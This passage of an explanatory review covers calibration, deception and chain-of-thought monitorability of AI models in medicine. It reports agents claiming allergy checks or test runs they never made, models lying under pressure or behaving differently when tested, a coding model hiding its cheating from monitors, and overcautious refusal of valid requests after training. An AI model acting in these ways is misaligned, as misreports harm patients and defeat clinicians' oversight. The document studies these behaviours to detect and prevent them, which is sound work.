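Gemini was the only model for which sampling agreement separated correct from incorrect answers much better than the first stated confidence did. With 94 cases, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The combined score had the lowest calibration error of the three for every model, but part of that gain may come simply from multiplying two fractions. The product is never larger than either fraction, and lowering an overconfident model's confidence usually improves its calibration. Han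 and colleagues devised the score on the same cases they used to test it, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

Repeated runs are slow and expensive. GPT-5 took 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens to run a case once, and 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens to run it twenty times. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable estimates, which would still take GPT-5 about 16 minutes. A hospital could send the requests in parallel to shorten the wait, but it would pay for the same number of tokens.

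High agreement between repeated runs does not rule out a repeated mistake, and it is also a poor sign that a model's stated reasons are faithful. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same output for 97% of 234 cases when researchers reran them 30 days later. Its accuracy was 86.3%, so it made about 32 errors. Only about seven outputs changed, so the model must have repeated at least 25 of those errors.

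### Results in medicine

Boie and colleagues tested each of six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average calibration error (0.060), followed by GPT-5 (0.063), and GPT-4o had the highest (0.127). Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident.

Calibration error varied more by specialty than by model. Averaged over the six models, it ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The lowest error is hard to distinguish from perfect calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% on 100 questions would still show an average error of about 0.024 by chance, and more if its answers were spread over several bins. The highest is too large to be explained by chance alone, although the questions in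 that specialty may have been harder or had more debatable answers.

A model that states 70% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of 0.10 because it is underconfident. This contradicts another claim by Boie and colleagues, that an error of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 90% confidence has no calibration error but is wrong in one decision out of ten.

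In the earlier comparison by Omar and colleagues, 12 models answered 1,965 questions (655 originals and two rewordings of each). Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Less accurate models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, was right 46% of the time and stated slightly higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. GPT-4o did better, with average confidence of 64% when right and 59% when wrong. But if its scores follow a bell curve, this gap corresponds to a discrimination of only about 0.6.

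The two studies don't show that calibration improved between 2025 and 2026, because they used different questions and asked for confidence in different ways. GPT-4o's accuracy was 74% in one and 86% in the other. Omar and colleagues also mainly compared confidence in right and wrong answers, which is evidence about discrimination, whereas Boie and colleagues measured calibration.

Stated confidence is also a poor guide to answer quality in tasks closer to clinical work. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 radiology reports. Three models that are now old, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each question twice and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. A judge model scored the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of them. The correlation between confidence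 and answer quality was at most 0.124, which is very weak.

The models gave a confidence of 8 or more to 129 of 146 clinically significant errors (88.4%), such as false reassurance about a new blood clot. (The paper's abstract counts 131 errors, but the figures for the three models add up to 146.) The main problem was that the models hardly ever expressed doubt, not that they were especially confident when they were wrong. The published rates imply that GPT-4o mini gave at least 8 to about 99% of all its answers and to 94% of its clinically significant errors. For Claude the figures were about 97% and 62%, so its low scores were rare but did signal a higher risk of a serious error.

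Results on patient data are similar. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini's average confidence in its readings of heart tracings was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.400, much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always stating 50%. ChatGPT was less confident and scored 0.230, but its average confidence also differed by only about two points between right and wrong readings.

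*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* had a language model predict a complication in patients with bleeding around the brain. The model's weakness was that its confidence varied so little between right and wrong predictions, averaging about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. About a quarter of its predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong. That is roughly the error rate a stated 75% implies, so the model may have been fairly well calibrated at that level, although the paper treats these errors as a sign of unreliability.

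These studies cover a small part of medical AI. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

### Sending uncertain cases to a clinician

A hospital can use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers a clinician must review before anyone acts on them, which is called deferral. In the study of mouth diseases, sending Claude's 18 low-confidence cases to a specialist would have caught 14 of its 16 errors and left 2 among the other 182 answers. Deferring every answer below 80% confidence would have caught all 16, but the specialist would have had to review 112 of the 200 cases. The hospital therefore has to choose the cutoff based on observed errors, not on how reassuring a score sounds. If a model gives nearly every answer a 9 out of 10, no cutoff will help much.

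*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral with data from 15,000 intensive-care patients. The study used conventional prediction models rather than language models. They calculated, from 36 measurements, the probability that a patient would die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours.

The researchers first tried a rule that combined the calibrated confidence (*C*) with a score for the quality of the explanation (*E*) and another for agreement with guidelines (*S*). The rule accepted a prediction without review if

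0.60*C* + 0.44*E* + 0.16*S* ≥ 0.70.

In the main test, on long stays, the method accepted 765 of 1,000 predictions, of which 141 (18.4%) were wrong. It deferred the other 235, of which 81 (34.5%) were wrong. Deferring the 235 least confident predictions instead left 140 errors among the accepted predictions, and deferring 235 at random left about 170.

The explanation score contributed almost nothing. The combined rule and the confidence-only rule made the same decision in 99.4% of cases in the main test, and in every case in 18 further combinations of model and task. This happened because *E* and *S* barely differed between patients, so they moved the cutoff for a whole model without changing the order of its predictions. The result is evidence against these particular scores, which measured features such as word count and keywords. A score that identified a bad explanation for an individual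 patient might do better.

Of the 222 errors, 141 were made with enough confidence to pass, and no confidence rule can distinguish an error from a correct prediction made with the same confidence.

### A cutoff with a guarantee

Yu and colleagues then set the cutoff in a way that limits the error rate among accepted predictions. The hospital proceeds as follows.

1. Choose an error budget, such as 20%.
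2. Take a sample of past patients with known outcomes and list possible cutoffs in advance. The researchers used 26, from 0.50 to 1.00.
3. For each cutoff, count the errors among the predictions that would pass, and test whether a true error rate above the budget could plausibly have produced so few.
4. Use the lowest cutoff that passes the test. If none passes, send every prediction to a clinician.

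Suppose the error budget is 20% and 300 predictions in the sample have a confidence of at least 0.80. If 35 of those predictions (12%) are wrong, the cutoff passes. If 50 (17%) are wrong, it fails, because a tool with a true error rate above 20% could make that few errors by chance. The test is strict because it accounts for trying 26 cutoffs. This strictness gives the hospital at least a 95% chance of choosing a cutoff that keeps the true error rate within the budget.

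For predictions of death, the method met a 10% budget while accepting between 86% and 97% of predictions. For long stays, the main model could almost never meet a 10% budget. At 20%, it accepted only 15% of predictions on average, and no cutoff passed in half of the trials. These failures are still useful because they show that the model was too weak for the task, whereas the first rule had accepted 77% of its predictions without any warning.

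Staying within the 10% error budget for predicting deaths does not show that a tool can identify patients who will die. In the data from about 200 US hospitals, 9.2% of patients died, so a tool that predicted survival for everyone would stay within the budget without identifying a single death. A hospital that cares most about missed deaths should set a separate budget for them.

### New patients and new model versions

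The guarantee holds only if future patients resemble those in the sample. Calibration in general has the same weakness, because the share of correct answers depends on the patients as well as the tool.

Suppose a tool diagnoses PE in 90% of patients who have it and in 10% of those who don't. In a department where half of the patients with suspected PE have it, 1,000 patients would produce 450 correct diagnoses of PE and 50 false ones, so a displayed confidence of 90% would be accurate. In a clinic where only 10% have it, the same number of patients would produce 90 correct diagnoses and 90 false ones. The tool's error rates for patients with and without PE are the same in both places, but only half of its PE diagnoses in the clinic are correct, so a displayed confidence of 90% would be far too high there.

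An average can also hide differences between groups of patients within one hospital. If answers stated at 90% confidence are right for 95% of men and 85% of women, and the groups are the same size, the overall calibration looks perfect. Boie and colleagues found a threefold difference between specialties, which is a reason to measure calibration separately for each important group. Each group needs enough cases, or chance will produce gaps that look real.

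A model's accepted predictions are sometimes almost as accurate on new patients. Yu and colleagues trained one of their models for predicting death on patients at a single Boston hospital. With the first rule, 5.7% of its accepted predictions were wrong there, compared with 6.1% at the other US hospitals with almost the same cutoff. However, those hospitals had a similar death rate, and the researchers still recommend setting the cutoffs locally.

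Updating a language model can change its calibration even if the patients stay the same, because the new version may be right more or less often or may use the confidence scale differently. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* reports that some kinds of further training change how a model expresses uncertainty in ways that its size, design and accuracy do not predict. Boie and colleagues warn of such drift but did not measure it. They did find a difference between two models from the same vendor, with GPT-4o's calibration error about twice GPT-5's.

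The hospital may not know that the model has changed. Abou-Bakr and colleagues used the vendors' websites, which displayed a model name but not the exact build. A cutoff chosen for one version is untested on the next until the hospital has checked it against cases with known outcomes, and the hospital needs to keep collecting outcomes after that.

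## When a mismatch is deception

The nurse in the invented case recorded that both legs looked normal. If the software reports to the physician that the left leg is swollen, the statement is false, but it is deceptive only if it also contradicts the system's own information and tends to create a false belief in the reader. A model that plays a patient with chest pain for medical students makes false statements, but it deceives nobody because the students know it is an exercise.

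If a system's "own information" in the first condition meant everything in its input, including the nurse's entry, every misreading would count as deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a behavioural test by Ward and colleagues that avoids this. In their account, a system believes a statement if it acts as though it has observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it observed that the statement was false. A tester could ask the model several times, in neutral terms, what the nurse recorded about the legs. If the model answers "swollen", it has misread the entry and its explanation contains an error. If it answers "normal", and switches to "swollen" when the tester changes the entry, it had the information and its explanation contradicted that information.

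Rationalisation and sycophancy are also easy to confuse with deception. A model rationalises when it gives reasons for an answer that something else determined, such as the "?PE" in the referral note. The reasons may all be true and consistent with the model's information, but the reader may still get a false impression of where the answer came from. Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. The term describes why a model said something, so a sycophantic answer can also be deceptive if the model had information that contradicted it.

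### Whether deception needs intent

Many definitions add intent to these conditions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard philosophical view defines deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief, which separates it from error, fiction and accidental misleading. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise requires a deliberate attempt. *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception by whether a system's output leads people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system, regardless of intent.

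*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why calling a mismatch deception can overstate the evidence. Its example is a program that flips two coins. One decides whether it prints that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it prints that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program prints that it will make the trade and hide it from the user, even though the two flips are independent. Software also picks a language model's tokens partly at random, so the model may have given a single false statement a low probability. Even a model that gives the false statement a high probability may be following a strategy from its prompt or training data.

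*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for behaviour like the poker player's. To identify it, a tester has to vary what the recipient seems to believe and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

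Shkolnikov suggests also comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with those that do not. A hospital could do this for an agent, a language model that can use other software, such as a patient record system. Suppose the agent should check for allergies before it suggests a drug. It skips the check for 200 patients but reports doing it for 40 of them (20%). It does the check for another 800 patients but reports skipping it for 8 of them (1%). Careless reporting alone should produce both errors at similar rates, so something else seems to make the agent more likely to report falsely that it did the check. This does not establish intent, because the model may simply have learned to write "allergies checked", a stock phrase in clinical notes.

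A physician who reads that phrase faces the same risk whether the agent wrote it out of habit or as a strategy. Smith and colleagues think that claims about a current model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, so a hospital that insisted on proof of intent would hardly ever record a case. The definition without intent is more useful for monitoring, but the word "deception" still suggests a motive nobody has shown. An incident report can avoid that argument by saying only that the agent reported an allergy check it did not make.

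Intent matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that misreports out of habit will probably continue after the hospital starts checking its reports, while one that misreports strategically might change its behavior.

### Four invented cases

**An AI scribe records a chest examination that never took place.** Suppose the consultation was a telephone call and the clinician said an examination was impossible, as in one of Fox and colleagues' tests. The transcript contradicts the note, and a later reader would believe that someone had listened to the patient's lungs. The note is deceptive if the model, when a tester asks, correctly says that the clinician did not examine the patient. But if the patient was in the room and nobody mentioned an examination, the entry is only unsupported, because the system had no information that contradicted it.

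**A model adopts a doctor's wrong guess and then finds reasons for it.** The model diagnoses pneumonia without the doctor's guess, but pulmonary embolism (PE) when told that the doctor suspects PE. This is sycophancy followed by rationalisation. It is unclear whether it is also deception, because a doctor's opinion is evidence and may have changed the model's assessment. Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt can alter what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make it say otherwise. The case for deception is stronger if the model writes in its chain of thought that the findings favour pneumonia and then tells the doctor that they favour PE.

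**An agent reports checking allergies when its log shows no such query.** The text an agent works from normally includes its queries and their results, so the agent has information that contradicts its report. A doctor who trusts the report may prescribe without checking for allergies. This is the clearest case of deception here, but if the software supplied the allergy list at the start, the agent could have checked it without a query.

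**A model answers differently when it appears to be under test.** It might recommend a scan for every suspected clot in the hospital's test set and be less cautious with real patients. Each answer could be defensible and no statement false, but the hospital would have a false belief about how the model behaves in use. Philosophers accept that actions can deceive as well as statements, but this difference would be deceptive only if it depended on signs of a test. Test cases are often shorter and tidier than real ones, which could change the answers for innocent reasons. A tester can check whether signs of a test affect the answers with a cue test, in which the cue is a line that describes the case as an evaluation.

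### Answers under pressure

A pressure test gives a model a reason to state a falsehood and compares its answer with the one it gives to a neutral question. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known collection of these tests, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). Each of its 1,500 examples pairs one fact with a prompt that encourages a false answer. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, two of them indirectly if the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. A judge model extracts the position from each answer, and a program compares the positions.

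By this measure, a model lies if what it says under pressure differs from what it believes. If it wrongly believes that a drug is safe and says so under pressure, it is inaccurate but honest. Evasive answers do not count as lies.

Published lie rates for ten models, all now old, ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. In a wider group of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The automated scoring matched manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

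Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of lying, but they wrote the intent into the MASK scenarios and did not check whether the models had it. Smith and colleagues object that some models may treat the scenarios as fiction. In one prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards documents beneath the White House, and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with false assurances, but it also described its posture and voice between the lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. Most of the Google models that Smith and colleagues asked rated most MASK prompts as much less realistic than prompts from real applications.

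A hospital can make its test more realistic by using ordinary documents. A tester could change the invented patient's D-dimer result to normal and ask the model neutrally whether the result is raised. In a separate conversation, the tester would supply the same record, add that radiology accepts scan requests only for patients with a raised D-dimer, and ask for a request letter. If the model answers "normal" in every neutral run but writes "raised D-dimer" in 12 of 50 letters, its rate of false statements under this pressure is 24%. The test works through any vendor's interface.

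In medicine, a user's mistake can be enough to pressure a model into giving a false answer. In *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues gave five models requests based on a false premise, such as one asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The researchers' earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B refused the most requests, 21. These models are now old. Their answers fit the definitions of both deception and sycophancy, since the models could identify the drugs and a patient might believe the answer.

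GPT-4 and GPT-4o did much better when the prompt allowed them to refuse and told them to recall the facts about the drugs before answering. They refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the correct reason. A hospital can add such instructions to its own tool and repeat the test.

Chen and colleagues also trained two models on 300 examples of refusals. GPT-4o-mini went from refusing 12% of false requests about cancer drugs to refusing 100%. But after training, it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and Llama3-8B with only 12. The researchers consider this a successful balance, but a tool that refused a quarter or more of valid requests would frustrate the staff who use it.

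### Classifiers trained on internal activity

Instead of comparing answers, researchers can look for signs of deception in the model's computation. As a model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. Researchers collect these lists from answers they have labelled honest or deceptive, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The simplest kind is a weighted sum,

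score = **w** · **h** + *b*,

where **h** is the list of numbers for a token, and the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from the labelled examples. The evaluator averages the score over the answer and raises an alarm above a threshold, set so that, for example, only 1% of ordinary answers exceed it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a classifier of this kind detected at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With a corrected threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

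The choice of examples may be a bigger problem than the threshold. Researchers usually obtain lies by telling a model to lie, and a classifier trained on such examples may have learned to recognise obedience or role-play rather than lying. Cooney and colleagues therefore also trained 13 models to hide something. One was trained to believe that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

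The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three classifiers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score 0.50.

| What the classifier uses | Lies that a prompt encouraged | Lies that training instilled |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity during a reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
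| Token probabilities in replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had used the same text to select the cases. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Their trained models may not resemble a model that accidentally learned to lie. None of these experiments used patient records.

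A hospital could run a classifier on a model's internal activity only if the model had open weights and ran on the hospital's own computers. The hospital would also need labelled examples of clinical deception, which would be hard to collect.

### Training models to report their own misconduct

A developer can also train a model to report what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report after its answer when the system requests one. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a second model rewards the report only for honesty, and reporting a violation never lowers the reward for the main answer.

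In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but some of the counts were wrong. It then wrote in the report that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the probability that the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it was 4.4%. The share of violations it failed to admit is a different figure, which depends on how often it broke instructions. If it broke them in half of all runs, it failed to admit about 9% of its violations (4.4/50); if it broke them in a tenth of runs, it failed to admit 44%. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. This limits the method in medicine, because a model that misreads a blood result without detecting the error cannot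 report it.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether honesty about small things carries over to larger ones by training models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when the prompt pressed them to conceal those objectives. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an add-on to report honestly. The add-on stays off while the model writes its main answer, so training it cannot change that answer. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a similar add-on on many models with known behaviours, so that it can make a new model describe its own learned behaviours.

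All of these methods require training the model, which most hospitals cannot do. A clinician can still ask a model without this training whether it checked the patient's allergies, but the reply is weak evidence. Shkolnikov points out that a later account need not describe anything that existed before the question.

### Comparing reports with logs

A hospital can check whether an agent did what it claims to have done without needing a theory of what the model believes. Each time an agent queries a record or a drug database, it makes a tool call, which the surrounding software can log.

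Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. The reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average, which is unsurprising because they were short summaries of long sessions. Some reports also made claims that no action supported, which is more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. A clinical agent that planned an allergy check and then skipped it might similarly report the check as done.

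The comparison with the log should rely on fixed rules where possible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a judge model for claims that their rules could not match, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The judge accepted 67% of these claims, while the human reader accepted 36%.

For the agent that suggests drugs, a hospital could proceed as follows.

1. List the actions that its reports claim, such as "checked allergies" or "compared with the previous X-ray".
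2. Decide in advance which tool call would carry out each action.
3. Search the session's log for that call, with the right patient and a time before the report.
4. Check that the call returned data and that the data support the claim.

An auditor should check the details of the call. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) mentions an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its call specified Ashburn. The clinical equivalent would be checking the wrong patient's allergies. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) says that an auditor should also count the sources, because an agent that opened only one document has not cross-checked anything.

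The log also has to be complete, and the agent must not be able to edit it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing completeness against a record that the agent does not write. In a hospital, the patient record system's access log could serve as this record if the agent's queries go through that system and the vendor identifies them. A reviewer can use a complete log to confirm that the agent retrieved the allergy list, but not that the list affected the drug it suggested.

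### Rates in recent models

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,532 pairs of tasks to measure the rate of deception in nine models, eight of them from 2026. Each pair had a neutral version with routine instructions and an induced version that kept the same facts and tools but added a penalty to avoid, a reward to gain, a gap in supervision or a conflict between goals. In some tasks, a tool failed and returned an explicit error message, and the researchers checked whether the agent reported success anyway.

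The table covers one model from each developer. The long tasks required the agent to revise earlier work as new facts arrived.

| | Tool tasks, neutral | Tool tasks, induced | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
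| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% | 27.1% | 33.1% | 94.0% |

In medicine and the life sciences, the induced rate was 74.3% across all models and tasks, more than 50 percentage points above the neutral rate. The judge model that made these classifications agreed with the combined verdict of human volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

The induced rates are hard to interpret as a tendency to deceive. In one scenario, the agent's department requires it to preserve the original conclusion of a claim assessment without reopening the review. An agent that then hides contrary evidence is partly obeying an instruction, much as a model may play the role a MASK prompt gives it. The neutral rates reflect ordinary use better, but they also come from invented tasks that gave the agent something to conceal.

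Obvious pressure may produce less deception than subtle pressure. With a single incentive, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of a set of tool tasks. When the researchers added the other three kinds of pressure, the rate fell to 19.3% and refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. A hospital that uses this method should therefore keep the pressure ordinary. In a test copy of its record system, it could make the allergy lookup return an error and, in half of the runs, tell the agent that the ward is behind on its prescriptions. It would then record how often the agent's report mentions the failed lookup.

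### What an alarm means when deception is rare

Deception may be much rarer in everyday clinical work than in tests designed to provoke it. Suppose a hospital's software produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 (0.1%) are deceptive. A detector that flags 95% of the deceptive outputs (its sensitivity) and 1% of the 99,900 honest ones (its false-alarm rate) would raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only 8.7% of the 1,094 alarms would be genuine.

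With *r* for the share of outputs that are deceptive, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

share of alarms that are genuine = *sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

In a vendor's test with 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest outputs, the same detector would raise 950 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be genuine. A hospital that sees only that result might expect nearly every alarm to be genuine, then spend about 182 hours reviewing 1,094 alarms at ten minutes each.

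If the detector caught all 100 deceptive outputs, the share of flagged outputs that are deceptive would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 49%. Running a second detector on the flagged outputs could also remove many false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same kind of prompted lies might react to the same harmless phrases.

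The number of alarms is also a poor measure of how much deception there is. If the false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, a tool that never deceived anyone would produce 1,100 alarms, six more than in the example.

Log comparison can also raise false alarms, for instance when the agent read the allergies in a document the software supplied. A reviewer can usually resolve these by looking for the allergy list in the agent's input. A classifier gives only a score, so the reviewer still has to work out which statement, if any, was false.

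## Whether a reader of the explanation can catch the fault

An explanation protects a patient only if a reader notices that something is wrong. In the invented case, that reader could be the emergency physician or a monitor, which is a program (usually a second language model) that reads every output and flags the suspicious ones. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the stated reasoning to detect or predict a given behaviour, such as copying "?PE" from a referral note.

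### Monitorability without faithfulness

An unfaithful explanation can still expose a fault. Even a passing mention of the referral in the chain of thought may be enough to warn the physician. A false statement can help too. If the explanation says "left leg swollen" but the nurse recorded that both legs looked normal, a physician who has read the nurse's entry will notice the contradiction.

An accurate explanation can be useless to a reader who has no time to read it. A chain of thought of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute, and the line that matters may be anywhere in it. A monitoring program can read all of it in seconds, so it may be able to check reasoning that is too long for a physician to check.

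*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. The paper distinguishes both from faithfulness. It also links monitorability to actions that require reasoning, because a model that can act without writing anything down may leave nothing for a reader to find.

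### Measuring it for an automated monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) introduced one of the broad collections of monitorability tests. OpenAI builds its own published evaluations on that work, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). These evaluations compare monitors with different access, such as only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or both. The improvement from reading the chain of thought is called uplift. If a clinical agent skips an allergy check, uplift might be close to zero because the log already shows the omission. Uplift could be large if the agent copies from a referral note, because the log doesn't record the copying.

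Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score from another collection, MonitorBench. It builds on the cue test and allows for runs in which the model would have given the same answer without the cue. If *a* is the share of runs that give the cued answer with the cue present, and *b* is the share without it, then

share due to the cue = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

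monitorability score = share of cued answers the monitor flags / share due to the cue,

with the score capped at 1.

Suppose a hospital runs one case ten times without "?PE" and ten times with it. The model diagnoses PE in 2 runs without the cue and in 8 with it, so the cue accounts for about 6 of those 8 diagnoses, or (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 75%. If the monitor flags the reasoning as relying on the referral in 3 of those 8 runs (37.5%), the score is 0.375/0.75, or 0.5.

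The formula has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every output would get a perfect score. A hospital using the formula would have to count false alarms separately. In Wang and colleagues' main tasks, the cue is always the correct answer, presented as a user's guess. Some models acknowledge correct hints much less often than wrong ones, as Afolabi and colleagues found with Claude, so a score from correct cues may not apply to referrals that contain a wrong guess.

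*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites several works, including one by Guan and colleagues, in which access to the chain of thought often improved monitoring substantially. However, Wang and colleagues report that more capable models tended to be less monitorable in MonitorBench, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than the company's earlier models.

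### Looped models

A model's design might also affect monitorability. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model does so several times and can therefore do more computation per token without writing more. If that computation replaces written reasoning, a monitor has less to read.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, two small open models that can be run with different numbers of loops. In a stress test where the prompt discouraged disclosure, going from four loops to eight cut the smaller model's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score did not fall consistently on the 65 health questions. The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were systematically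 less monitorable.

This is weak evidence either way for a hospital, because the models are tiny by current standards and the researchers ran each question only four times per condition. Still, a looped design alone doesn't prove that a medical tool's reasoning has become unreadable.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Anwar and colleagues tried to raise monitorability through training. Their method has the model write several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an answer. It rewards a chain if the answer that followed it is more probable after that chain than after the others:

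reward = [log *p*(answer | its own chain) − log(average *p*(answer | each chain))] / length of the answer.

Suppose one chain supports PE and another supports pneumonia. The probability of PE is 90% after the first and 10% after the second, so the average is 50%. For a one-token answer, the reward for the first chain is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both chains were so vague that the probability of PE was 50% after each, the reward would be zero.

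The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which saves money but leaves out steps. A judge model scored legibility and coverage from 0 to 4 and combined the scores. Shortening the reasoning lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48 on hard science questions. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

In a harder test, the researchers started with a coding model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and not mention the cheating in its reasoning. They retrained it with and without a limit on how much the answers that follow a given chain of reasoning could change.

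| | Cheated | Solved the task properly | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

In 1,000 tasks, the original model would cheat undetected about 850 times and the model retrained with the limit about 170 times, a drop that comes mostly from less cheating. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the retrained model's cheats.

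None of these experiments involved medicine. In a medical case, a chain that lists leg swelling and a raised D-dimer would earn a high reward because it predicts the answer "PE" very well, even if the referral note had led the model to both the chain and the answer. The judge's 0-to-4 score has the same flaw, because a short, tidy argument for PE is legible and looks complete.

### What developers disclose

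A hospital that buys a tool built on a vendor's model depends on the developer for most of this information. Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose that developers report one indicator for each condition. They then audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and gave all three companies identical marks.

| Condition | What a developer would report | Disclosure by all three |
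|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text, and details of the model's design | Partial |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It is faithful | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
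| It adds something to watching actions alone | Uplift | Full |

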